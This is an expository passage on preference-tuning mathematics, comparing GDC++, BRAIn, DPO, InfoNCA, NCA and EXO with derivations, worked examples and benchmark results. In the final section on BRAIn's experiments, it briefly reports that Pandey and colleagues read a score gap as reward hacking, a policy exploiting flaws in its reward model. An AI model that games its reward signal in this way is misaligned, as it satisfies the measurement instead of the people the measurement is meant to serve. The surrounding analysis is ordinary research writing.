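GDC++ can average Z over training because its tasks have no prompts. In preference tuning, each prompt has its own Z(x) and may come up only a few times. When Korbak and colleagues estimated Z(x) from a batch of responses to each prompt in 2021, they added a small constant to the estimate before dividing by it, because a batch with no acceptable response gives an estimate of zero.

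A rough estimate of Z can be good enough for a baseline. In the example, estimating Z from four separate responses raises the variance from 2.53 to 2.99, which is still far below 7.23.

Reusing the same responses for the baseline and the gradient causes a different problem, because each response's reward then affects its own baseline. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes that the gradient is unbiased as long as the two are independent. If all four responses in a batch are A, the estimated Z is 1, so every weight is zero and the batch produces no update, although the true weights are −1.1. On policy, with four responses per prompt, reusing the responses reduces the expected update by a quarter but does not change its direction.

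*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that rare high rewards make Z(x) hard to estimate because the exponential magnifies them. If D has a probability of one in a thousand, the true value of Z(x) is 2.19, but 99.6% of four-response batches contain no D and give an average estimate of about 1.8. Almost all the other batches give an estimate just above 100.

Developers can instead estimate Z(x) before training, since it does not depend on the policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this by sampling N responses per prompt from the SFT model. For a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones,

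Z(x) = 1 − s + s exp(1/β),

where s is the share of correct answers. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but a low β magnifies it. At β = 0.1 and s = 1%, Z(x) is 221, yet eight samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time and then give an estimate of 1.

*DISA* (2026) shares information between prompts by fitting a small model to noisy estimates of log Z(x), one for each training prompt. It keeps this model fixed during reinforcement learning. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that taking the logarithm makes the estimate of log Z(x) too low on average, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/N. GDC++ avoids this bias by subtracting Z itself, but it still needs an estimate for every prompt.

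## The self-normalised baseline

GDC++ needs an estimate of Z(x) for every prompt, and its baseline contains the ratio π/q, which can become very large for long responses. BRAIn (Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference), by Pandey and colleagues, addresses both problems by dividing each P/q and π/q by its sum over the batch. The normalised ratios cannot exceed 1, and Z(x) cancels.

### One update

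BRAIn has the usual target p*, which Pandey and colleagues reach through Bayes' rule. For one prompt x, an update has four steps:

1. Draw n responses y1, …, yn from the proposal q.
2. Compute P/q for each response and divide it by the total over the n responses. This gives the target weights a1, …, an.
3. Compute π/q for each response and divide it by its own total. This gives the policy weights b1, …, bn.
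4. Move the parameters along Σ_i (a_i − b_i) ∇log π(y_i|x).

The update raises the probability of a response if its share under the policy is smaller than its share under the target, and lowers it if the policy share is larger.

Suppose the first batch in the running example consists of A and D. The SFT model is still both the proposal and the policy.

| Response | P/q | Target weight | π/q | Policy weight | Weight on the score |
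|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.389 |
| D | 8 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.389 |

DPO's initial weights are ±0.5, with the sign set by the label, and they average to the same ±0.389 over many Bradley-Terry labels. BRAIn takes the strength of the preference from the reward model, so it has no label noise.

Whenever the policy is its own proposal, π/q is 1 for every response and all the policy weights are 1/n. Write w_i for P/q and w̄ for its average over the batch. The weight on a score is then

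a_i − 1/n = (w_i − w̄) / (n w̄).

Since w̄ is the batch's estimate of Z, on-policy BRAIn amounts to GDC++ with Z estimated from the same responses and the result divided by that estimate. This division puts prompts with small and large Z(x) on the same scale.

### The training schedule

Pandey and colleagues repeat this update inside a loop that occasionally replaces the proposal:

1. Start with the SFT model as both the proposal and the policy.
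2. Pick some prompts at random and draw 32 responses to each from the proposal. Store the rewards, the log-probabilities under the proposal and the SFT model, and the target weights.
3. Add these responses to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Take 250 gradient steps. Each uses four prompts from the pool, with all 32 responses to each, and recomputes only the policy weights.
5. Copy the policy into the proposal and return to step 2, for 40 rounds in all.

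This makes 10,000 steps of 128 responses each. Unlike GDC, BRAIn replaces the proposal on a fixed schedule, without checking that the policy has moved closer to the target. It also keeps old responses, so in the last round about half the training prompts have responses from a proposal at least 20 rounds old. Reusing these responses is valid in principle because each is stored with its log-probability under the proposal that produced it.

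Pandey and colleagues depart from the theory by averaging the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, whereas the probability of the whole response requires their sum. Averaging keeps the ratios moderate for long responses, but if they do so throughout the weights, it also changes the target. For responses of L tokens, the target and policy weights then agree when log(π/p0) equals L r/β plus a constant, which is the optimum for a temperature of β/L. With their β = 1 and responses of 100 tokens, the target would be as sharp as one at β = 0.01.

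### Where the two sets of weights come from

Pandey and colleagues introduce the policy weights as a baseline: they estimate the expected score from the batch with self-normalised weights and subtract the estimate. The same update also follows from a single expression, the sum over the batch of target weight times log policy weight:

Σ_i a_i log b_i.

By the definition of b_i,

log b_i = log π(y_i|x) − log q(y_i|x) − log Σ_j π(y_j|x)/q(y_j|x).

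The middle term does not depend on the policy. The gradient of the last logarithm is Σ_j b_j ∇log π(y_j|x), because ∇π = π ∇log π. Hence

∇log b_i = ∇log π(y_i|x) − Σ_j b_j ∇log π(y_j|x).

Multiplying by a_i and summing, with the target weights adding up to one, gives

∇ Σ_i a_i log b_i = Σ_i (a_i − b_i) ∇log π(y_i|x).

The baseline is thus the gradient of the normalising sum. The expression is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss for a multiple-choice question, where the n responses are the options, the target weights are the correct probabilities and the policy weights are the model's predicted probabilities.

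Both sets of weights sum to one, so their differences sum to zero in every batch, whereas the GDC++ weights sum to zero only on average. The logits of responses outside the batch therefore stay the same in the toy policy, as they do with DPO's pairs. Z(x) cancels when the target weights are normalised. In a batch of one response, both weights equal 1, so the gradient is zero.

The update also vanishes in every batch once the policy equals the target. π/q is then P/q divided by Z, and normalising removes the Z, so a_i = b_i for every response, whatever the proposal. With GDC++, this happens only if the estimate of Z is exact. If the SFT model is the proposal and Z is estimated at 2.5 when its true value is 2.1, the GDC++ weights at the optimum would be −0.19 for A and −1.52 for D. These errors cancel on average but still disturb individual updates.

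Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, explains that even the ideal proposal cannot bring the variance of a self-normalised estimate to zero unless the quantity being averaged is constant. BRAIn's update is still noiseless at the optimum because it subtracts one self-normalised estimate from another made with the same responses. Both estimates are noisy there, but their errors are identical and cancel.

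Later methods for reasoning models have adopted the same form. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the weights never exceed 1 in magnitude, sum to zero and reach zero when the policy matches the target, though they build the target from the current policy instead of the SFT model. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) normalises the policy's raw probabilities without dividing by the proposal. For A and D at the start, that would make the policy weights 0.91 and 0.09. Common responses then count twice, once because they appear more often in the sample and again through their weights.

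### The cost of normalising

Self-normalising biases the estimate of the forward KL gradient. The bias is largest in small batches, and in preference tuning the batch size n is only the number of responses to one prompt. The table gives the expected push on D's logit at the start of training, with the SFT model as the proposal.

| Responses per prompt | Expected push on D |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
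| 4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.13 |
| Exact forward-KL step | 0.14 |

With two responses, the whole update is also only 41% as long as the exact step. Its direction is nearly right, but it pushes B up slightly where the exact step pushes it down.

The bias comes from dividing by w̄. A batch that contains D has a large w̄, so the division shrinks D's weight whenever D is present. The effect is strong if D has a probability of one in a thousand and a weight of 400. About 3% of batches of 32 then contain D, and in those batches w̄ is about 14, while Z is 2.19. BRAIn pushes D's logit up by about 0.85 in those batches, whereas GDC++, rescaled by Z, would push it up by 5.7. Averaged over all batches, BRAIn's push is 0.027, about 15% of the exact value of 0.182.

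In such cases, therefore, BRAIn is less noisy partly because, like DPO, it learns more slowly about rare, excellent responses. Refreshing the proposal reduces the bias, because D appears in more batches as the policy learns to produce it.

Like GDC++ with Z estimated from the same responses, BRAIn gets no training signal from a batch that contains only A, because it has no outside estimate of Z that would show A to be too common.

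When D has its usual probability of 5%, BRAIn is modestly less noisy than an ideal GDC++ given the exact value of Z. For large batches at the start of training, BRAIn's noise ratio is 4.0 per response, against 5.4 for this ideal GDC++. BRAIn's larger advantage in the example is that it needs no estimate of Z.

### The objective that BRAIn minimises

Although the update is a biased estimate of the forward KL gradient, it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of another divergence. Pandey and colleagues call this the self-normalised KL and define it as

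D_n(p*||π) = E[Σ_i a_i log(a_i/b_i)],

where the average is over batches of n responses from the proposal q. For each batch, the sum is an ordinary KL divergence between the target weights and the policy weights. In the example it starts at 0.075 for n = 2 and approaches the forward KL, 0.248, as n grows.

The first theorem in the BRAIn paper states that the expected BRAIn update equals −∇D_n. The target weights and the proposal do not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the log b_i term contributes to the gradient, and the derivation above gives that contribution for each batch. The equality is exact, even at n = 2.

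The second theorem states that D_n is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the target. D_n is never negative because it is an average of KL divergences. To show that it is zero only at the target, suppose the policy differs from the target. Since probabilities sum to one, the policy must give some response y+ too little probability and some other response y− too much. Consider a batch with one copy of y+ and n − 1 copies of y−. The target weights for this batch give more weight to y+ than the policy weights do, so its KL divergence is positive. The proposal can generate this batch, so D_n is positive too. This requires n to be at least two, since with a single response D_n is zero for every policy.

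Both theorems assume that the policy can produce every response that the target can, and that the proposal can produce every response that the policy can. Ordinary language models satisfy these assumptions, but sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can violate them. If such a setting removed D in the example, BRAIn could still bring A, B and C to their target proportions of 5:6:6, but the data would not determine D's probability.

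Old responses can stay in the pool because, by the second theorem, D_n has its minimum at p* for every proposal that satisfies the assumption. The proposal affects how much each batch counts, but the objective still has its minimum at p* when proposals are mixed. The theorem does not establish whether, or how quickly, gradient descent will find this minimum in a neural network.

Ma and Collins (2018) had already proved a similar result in another field. Their paper, *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studies models that learn to pick a real example out of a set that also contains K artificial ones. The ranking version of this method recovers the true distribution for any K, given enough data and a model able to represent it. Estimating the likelihood gradient by importance sampling instead leaves a bias that disappears only as K goes to infinity.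 The ranking loss has the same form as BRAIn's, with one set of batch-normalised weights for the true distribution and another for the model.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, applied this idea to preference tuning. They imagine that one of K responses came from the target and the rest from the SFT model. The probability that response i came from the target is exp(r_i/β) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch, which is BRAIn's target weight when the SFT model is the proposal. Training the policy to predict which response came from the target gives BRAIn's loss for that proposal, if a scaling coefficient in their version is set to 1. Their proof of the optimum uses the true Z(x), but in practice they replace it with a batch estimate. Pandey and colleagues' theorem covers the batch-estimate version directly.

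### Targets the policy cannot represent

If the policy cannot represent the target, the two divergences may have different minima. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an exact condition for when softmax-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features up to a normalising term, can represent the target. They can do so only if the reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, up to a constant for each prompt.

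Suppose the policy in the example has one parameter, which raises the probabilities of C and D relative to those of A and B but leaves the ratios of A to B and C to D unchanged. The policy then cannot match the target, because A and B have different rewards, as do C and D. The table compares the best policy under each divergence, with pairs of responses drawn from the SFT model.

| β | Combined probability of C and D, forward KL | Combined probability of C and D, self-normalised KL, n = 2 |
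|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 46.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 71.2% |

Minimising the forward KL gives C and D the same combined probability as they have under the target, while minimising the self-normalised KL gives them less. Larger batches close this gap, and a different proposal would move the optimum again. The number of responses and the choice of proposal therefore affect where training ends, whereas they would otherwise affect only how it reaches the target.

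This situation is likely in practice. Pandey and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which change a model through a relatively small set of added parameters, so their policies may not have been able to match the target exactly. They did not measure how far apart the two optima were.

### A test with Gaussian distributions

To isolate the baseline's effect on variance, Pandey and colleagues replaced the language model with a normal distribution. The target, policy and proposal all have variance 1. The target has mean 0, the policy has mean 1, and the proposal's mean varies from 0 to 1. For each proposal, they drew 8 samples, computed the GDC, GDC++ and BRAIn gradients, and measured how much each varied over 2,000 repetitions. They concluded that the self-normalised baseline reduces variance.

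The set-up is simple enough to check by calculation. The definitions imply the following variances for the gradient with respect to the policy's mean. The first two columns of variances are exact and the last is approximate.

| Mean of the proposal | GDC | GDC++ | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1 (the policy) | 1.57 | 1.20 | 0.2 |

BRAIn's variance hardly depends on the proposal. Its estimate is the difference between two weighted averages of the same eight numbers, so it can't exceed the distance between the largest and smallest of them, whereas the GDC and GDC++ estimates have no such limit. When the samples come from the target, the GDC++ baseline makes the gradient noisier than using no baseline, because π/q then varies while P/q is constant.

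Here too, BRAIn has lower variance but is biased. When the proposal equals the policy, its average estimate is about −0.76, while the true gradient is −1. Its mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, is still lower, at about 0.26 compared with 1.20 for GDC++. When the proposal equals the target, plain GDC is the most accurate of the three, but a developer who could sample from the target would not need importance weights.

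The comparison favours GDC++ in one respect, because Z is known to be 1. But it uses a single parameter and ratios far less extreme than those between long texts, so it cannot show how much of the reduction carries over to a language model.

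## Whether a reward-conditioned posterior unifies the two families

The BRAIn update works with any target distribution whose probabilities a developer can compute up to a constant factor. Pandey and colleagues chose as their target the SFT model's distribution over responses given that the response is good. They present the result as connecting distribution matching and DPO, because both share this target and a restricted version of BRAIn has the same loss as DPO.

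### Conditioning on a good response

Let G equal 1 if a response is good and 0 if it is not. The SFT model serves as the prior, and p(G=1|x,y), the chance that response y is good, serves as the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines them into the reward-conditioned posterior:

p(y|x,G=1) = p0(y|x) p(G=1|x,y) / p(G=1|x).

The denominator is the share of the SFT model's responses that are good. If A, B, C and D in the running example are good with probability 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, that share is 26.25% and the posterior is p* at β = 1.

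RSO accepts responses with these same probabilities, so its rejection sampling already draws from this posterior. It needs about four draws per accepted response in this example, and far more when good responses are rare. BRAIn trains a policy to produce such samples directly, which is the "amortized inference" in its name.

Other methods put the condition into the model's input. Pandey and colleagues mention Decision Transformer (2021), which conditions on a token for how good the output should be, and Quark (2022), which does this with thresholds on a reward model. Suppose a threshold marks C and D as good, and A and B as bad. A model that learned these labels perfectly would answer a request for a good response with C 75% of the time and D 25% of the time, since the label does not distinguish between them. This is also a posterior, with a likelihood of 0 or 1. BRAIn's policy takes only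 the prompt as input, so its user has no label to change when generating text. It learns a single posterior in which the likelihood rises gradually with the reward.

### Why the posterior equals p*

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive goodness g, and labellers choose y1 over y2 with probability g1/(g1 + g2). Pandey and colleagues use p(G=1|x,y) as g, and their reward model fits g as exp(r/β). Hence

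p(G=1|x,y1) / p(G=1|x,y2) = exp((r1 − r2)/β).

The likelihood is therefore c(x) exp(r/β), where c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. In Bayes' rule it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

p(y|x,G=1) = p0(y|x) exp(r/β) / Σ p0(y′|x) exp(r′/β) = p*(y|x).

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on treating g as a probability, which the Bradley-Terry model does not require. If labellers instead judge each response separately and record a preference only when exactly one of the two is good, their choices still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but g is the odds of being good, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of being good. When g is 1, 2, 4 and 8, p is 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. The same preferences are then compatible with a very different posterior, which gives D only 7% and A 41%.

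Pandey and colleagues also say the posterior generalises p*, since a developer could use another likelihood, such as a classifier's probability that a response is harmless. This adds little to what DPG could already do, because it accepts any non-negative score as its target. Even GDC's target of 50% biographies of women fits the formula, with a likelihood of 1 for biographies of women and 0.08 for the rest, though G then no longer means "good" in any ordinary sense.

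### KL penalties as Bayesian inference

The same posterior had appeared two years earlier in an argument about reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set the likelihood to exp(r), with rewards that are never positive. They then looked for a lower bound on the log-probability that a response is good. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives one for any policy:

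log p(G=1|x) = log E_π[p0 exp(r)/π] ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π||p0).

The right-hand side is the usual objective J at β = 1. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and maximising it is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. The gap between the two sides is KL(π||p*), so maximising J brings the policy closer to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that this equivalence was already known in control as inference, which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

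KL-penalised reinforcement learning and BRAIn therefore approximate the same posterior, but KL-penalised reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL, while BRAIn uses a self-normalised version of the forward KL. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue for separating the choice of posterior from the method of approximating it. A developer whose tuned model behaves badly can then ask whether the target was wrong or the policy failed to reach it.

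They also argue that the method works because of the divergence rather than the reward maximisation. Reward maximisation without a penalty makes models degenerate, while GDC gets results comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning without maximising a reward. However, GDC's policies often stopped well short of their targets, so the GDC results support the argument less strongly than the degeneration does.

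The equivalence also assumes that training has converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives similar results to stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. A policy whose training stops early may not match the posterior for any β.

Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π||p0). Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their account did not yet explain this pattern. The posterior does have this property in a simple case. If rewards under the SFT model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then expected reward is s²/β higher under p* than under the SFT model, and the divergence of p* from the SFT model is s²/(2β²). The gain in reward is therefore s times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relation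 holds across optimal policies with different values of β, whereas the reported pattern comes from successive stages of training.

### From BRAIn to DPO

BRAIn's loss for one batch is −Σ a_i log b_i, where a_i are the target weights and b_i the policy weights. Take two responses from the SFT model, which is also the proposal. At β = 1, the weights of the first response are

a1 = σ(r1 − r2),
b1 = σ(log(π(y1|x)/p0(y1|x)) − log(π(y2|x)/p0(y2|x))).

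The expression for b1 is the probability that DPO at β = 1 assigns to a labeller preferring y1. To complete the reduction, Pandey and colleagues replace the softmax over rewards with an argmax, which gives the higher-reward response a target weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The zero weight removes one term of the loss, leaving −log b for the preferred response. This is the DPO loss, and the resulting method is DPO-sft.

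However, the argmax changes the target by making every comparison look certain, which pushes the ratio between the two probabilities towards infinity, as in the IPO paper's objection to DPO. In the example, the loss would keep falling as the policy moved all its probability to D, although p* gives D only 19%.

The reduction works without the argmax if the labels are random. Suppose a labeller prefers y1 with the Bradley-Terry probability a1. The DPO loss is −log b1 when the labeller chooses y1 and −log b2 otherwise, so its average is

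−a1 log b1 − a2 log b2.

That is BRAIn's loss for the pair under any policy, so a preference label is a noisy version of BRAIn's soft weight. This is why DPO's initial weights of ±0.5 on A and D average to BRAIn's ±0.389.

Replacing DPO's labels with soft weights leaves the expected first update in the example unchanged but reduces its noise ratio from 16.6 to 2.9, so the contrastive method is noisier here. The comparison somewhat favours BRAIn, because the soft weights come from a reward model that developers usually train on the same kind of noisy labels. Training averages out much of that noise, but any remaining error shifts the target.

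This derivation requires only that the weights sum to one within the batch, and it does not use G. Self-normalisation therefore connects the two losses, while Bayes' rule lets us interpret their shared target.

### Where the reduction stops

BRAIn's policy weight does not contain the temperature β, so its reduction to DPO holds only at β = 1. At other temperatures, the two losses have the same optimum but different updates. With β = 0.5, BRAIn's weight on D in the pair A, D starts at 0.485, while DPO's averages 0.194. Both weights fall to zero when D is 6.4 times as likely as A.

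Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) connect the two at any β in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. They replace the policy in the policy weights with a blend proportional to π^β p0^(1−β), and the target with p0 exp(r)/Z. The blend matches this target if and only if π is proportional to p0 exp(r/β). With these changes, the two-response loss becomes DPO at the chosen β. But at β = 0.1, training fits a blend in which the SFT model's log-probabilities have nine times the weight of the policy's.

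Choosing β freely also departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. If exp(r) is the chance that a response is good, exp(r/β) raises that chance to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, the target is what Bayes' rule would give after two independent judgements that the response is good. If there was only one, the update counts the same evidence twice. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, therefore calls p* a Gibbs posterior and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

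In Pandey and colleagues' derivation, β is part of the model of human preferences, so the update is ordinary Bayesian inference when β has the value used to fit the reward model. They also vary β to trade reward against distance from the SFT model. Changing β without refitting the rewards turns the target into a Gibbs posterior.

**Bounded rewards.** A probability cannot exceed 1, so exp(r) can be one only if r is never positive. If each prompt has a highest reward, subtracting it solves this without changing the posterior. But the constant subtracted does affect each response's chance of being good. In the example, subtracting log 80 instead of log 8 would give D a 10% chance instead of 100%. Comparisons establish that D is eight times as likely to be good as A, but not that either is good. On a prompt where every response is poor, the posterior still favours the least poor ones.

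The reduction assumes that both responses come from the SFT model, but Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that public preference pairs often come from other models. BRAIn would correct for this by dividing by the true proposal's probability, whereas DPO divides the policy's probability by p0 whatever the source of the pairs. If the proposal produced all four responses equally often, BRAIn's initial weight on D in the pair A, D would be 0.354, while DPO's average would remain 0.389. Both would still fall to zero when D was 0.8 times as likely as A.

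If the pairs cover enough of the possible responses, a flexible policy can therefore reach p* with either method. With real models, coverage may matter more. In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 models, related methods produced nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but different updates when coverage was poor.

BRAIn does not reduce to SLiC, because SLiC's hinge loss contains no p0 and so cannot have p* as its target. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that breaks preference losses into components, places SLiC's reference policy only in its separate supervised term. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the gradient when the preferred response also serves as the supervised term's target. Once the margin is met, the hinge loss stops lowering the rejected response's probability, but the supervised term keeps raising the preferred response's probability.

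### Unifying the contrastive losses

A different framework does cover SLiC's hinge. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as binary classification and apply a convex function f to β times

ρ = log(π(yw|x)/p0(yw|x)) − log(π(yl|x)/p0(yl|x)).

A logistic f gives DPO, a squared f gives IPO, and a hinge gives the SFT-relative version of SLiC that Liu and colleagues had tested. The framework allows pairs from any source and does not assume Bradley-Terry preferences.

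The reward-conditioned posterior unifies the form of these losses but not their targets. If eight labels in nine favour D over A, then at β = 1 the logistic loss is lowest when D is 0.80 times as likely as A, the squared loss when it is 0.22 times as likely, and the hinge loss when it is 0.27 times as likely. Only the logistic loss gives the ratio in p*, because under Bradley-Terry preferences it recovers the true reward up to a constant. But Tang and colleagues found that the variants performed similarly on summarisation once they tuned β for each. The choice of target may matter less in practice than these ratios suggest, because a different β can partly compensate.

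### InfoNCA and NCA

Chen and colleagues call their noise-contrastive loss InfoNCA. Its temperature α divides the rewards, and its coefficient β multiplies log(π/p0). With β = 1, InfoNCA is exactly BRAIn with the SFT model as a fixed proposal.

At other values of β, InfoNCA's optimum is proportional to p0 exp(r/(αβ)), so the temperature is αβ. With K = 2, InfoNCA reduces to DPO at any β as α goes to zero, but this limit is again the argmax and has the same problem with certainty. By contrast, BRAIn's proposal distribution can follow the policy as it improves.

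Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each scored by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, InfoNCA scored 7.63. DPO scored 7.34 with one pair per prompt and 7.38 with all six pairs. InfoNCA's soft weights helped more than the additional pairs, though the differences are small. The UltraFeedback responses came from various models, which breaks the assumption that the noise comes from the SFT model.

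Their other method, NCA, classifies each response separately as coming from the target or from the SFT model. It fits the level of each log-probability ratio, whereas DPO and InfoNCA fit only the differences between these ratios. This helps keep preferred responses from becoming less likely during training.

Fitting levels brings back the partition function. Like InfoNCA, NCA in practice replaces the true Z(x) with an estimate from the K responses. In InfoNCA this leaves the optimum at p*, while in NCA it moves the optimum. With pairs from the SFT model and α = β = 1, the best NCA policy in the example has these probabilities:

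| Response | SFT model | NCA optimum, K = 2 | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.386 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.326 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.208 | 0.286 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.190 |

The optimum approaches p* as K grows, but with few responses NCA stays closer to the SFT model than its derivation implies.

That restraint may be useful when the preferred response is a correct solution to imitate. On eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, pairwise NCA raised Mistral 7B's average from 24.5 to 35.7, compared with 25.5 for DPO. Two sets of arithmetic word problems account for most of NCA's gain. For the larger Mixtral 8×7B, NCA raised the average from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1.

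### Which KL divergence DPO approximates

KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to p*, and developers often describe DPO as a simpler way to do this. Ji and colleagues prove that a generalised DPO, with soft labels and K responses from the SFT model, follows the gradient of the forward KL as K goes to infinity. Their alternative, Efficient Exact Optimization (EXO), swaps the two sets of weights to minimise Σ b_i log(b_i/a_i), which approaches the reverse KL.

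Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, extend this to a family of divergences and obtain DPO and EXO as special cases. They call DPO's divergence the reverse KL because they write the arguments in the opposite order, but the formula is the same KL(p*||π).

Ordinary DPO uses two responses rather than infinitely many. The table adds the reverse KL and EXO to the previous section's comparison, in which the policy can only move probability between the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. Each figure is the combined probability of C and D at the optimum, again with pairs from the SFT model. The DPO row uses soft labels and an untempered policy, so it is the same as BRAIn with two responses.

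| Loss | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 47.6% | 76.7% |
| Soft-label DPO, two responses | 46.5% | 71.2% |
| Reverse KL | 47.8% | 77.1% |
| EXO, two responses | 47.8% | 77.1% |

The two KL divergences almost agree here, so using only two responses hurts DPO more than using the forward KL. EXO has the same optimum as the reverse KL even with only two responses, though this need not hold for other policies.

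EXO's updates also have drawbacks. The weight EXO gives a pair is the product of the two policy weights and the gap between the target's log-ratio and the policy's. For A and D, this weight starts at 0.52, compared with 0.389 for BRAIn, and it grows without limit as the difference in rewards increases. With human labels, EXO also has to treat each label as slightly uncertain, because the reverse KL to a label treated as certain is infinite.

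Ji and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The figures are win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Training signal | Method | Against the SFT model | Against the preferred summary in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| Preference pairs | EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Reward model | Soft-label DPO | 70.0% | 41.0% |
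| Reward model | PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| Reward model | EXO | 88.5% | 64.0% |

EXO outperforms soft-label DPO by a large margin, although both methods learned from the same reward model. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the forward KL, which they say makes a limited policy spread its probability too widely. They give the same explanation for a separate test on film reviews, where soft-label DPO improved with four responses per prompt but got worse with eight. Chen and colleagues, however, saw InfoNCA improve as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to four, the most they tried.

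The experiments also used the same temperature settings for both methods. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that different losses need different values of β, so some of EXO's lead may be due to these shared settings. The proof identifies the divergence that DPO approaches with many responses, but the experiments do not show that this divergence causes DPO's worse results.

### The weights side by side

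The table shows the weights each method puts on responses A and D at β = 1, with the SFT model as the proposal and without SLiC's supervised term. Each cell lists the weight on A first.

| Method | Weight | Policy at the SFT model | Policy at p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDC | P/q | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| GDC++ | P/q − Zπ/q | −1.1, +5.9 | 0, 0 |
| BRAIn | target weight − policy weight | −0.389, +0.389 | 0, 0 |
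| DPO, label favours D | label − policy weight | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.111, +0.111 |
| DPO, label favours A | label − policy weight | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.889, −0.889 |
| SLiC, label favours D | ±1 inside the margin, otherwise 0 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| SLiC, label favours A | ±1 inside the margin, otherwise 0 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |

When eight in nine labels favour D, averaging the two DPO rows over the labels gives the BRAIn row in both columns. SLiC's average weight on D is +0.889 at the start and still +0.778 at p*, so SLiC pushes the policy past the target that the other methods share.

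## What the preference-tuning experiments show about variance

The main evidence that noisy gradients kept distribution matching out of preference tuning comes from Pandey and colleagues' 2024 experiments with BRAIn. They used two standard tasks: summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and continuing conversations from Anthropic HH, a dataset of human judgements about which replies are more helpful and harmless.

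### BRAIn's results

For the summarisation task, training started from a public summarisation model, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. For the conversation task, it started from Llama-7B fine-tuned on the preferred replies, with a fine-tuned GPT-J as the reward model. DPO trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, while DPO-sft, RSO and BRAIn each used the reward model and 32 sampled responses per prompt.

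The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge ranks the model's response above the dataset's reference answer. The two judges were the reward model used in training and Mixtral-8x7B, a separate language model.

| Task | Judge | DPO | DPO-sft | RSO | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Training reward model | 54.6% | 87.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| Anthropic HH | Mixtral | 67.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 74.4% |
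| TL;DR | Training reward model | 86.7% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| TL;DR | Mixtral | 60.3% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

The training reward model gives higher scores to methods that trained on it. DPO-sft leads DPO by 33 points on HH under this reward model, but the two are level under Mixtral. Pandey and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. BRAIn still leads when Mixtral is the judge, by about 7 points on HH and 4 on TL;DR, with 95% margins of about 1.3 points on each figure. These margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

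GPT-4 also compared BRAIn's responses directly with those of each rival, on 500 prompts per task. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| BRAIn against | HH, wins | HH, losses | TL;DR, wins | TL;DR, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.0% | 21.4% | 42.1% | 38.3% |
| DPO-sft | 45.4% | 20.2% | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| RSO | 44.2% | 20.3% | 45.1% | 37.3% |

On HH, BRAIn won about twice as often as it lost. (Its published wins, ties and losses against DPO add up to only 97%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) Its advantage on TL;DR was much smaller. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the gap between wins and losses is about 4 points, so its 3.8-point lead over DPO there could easily be chance.

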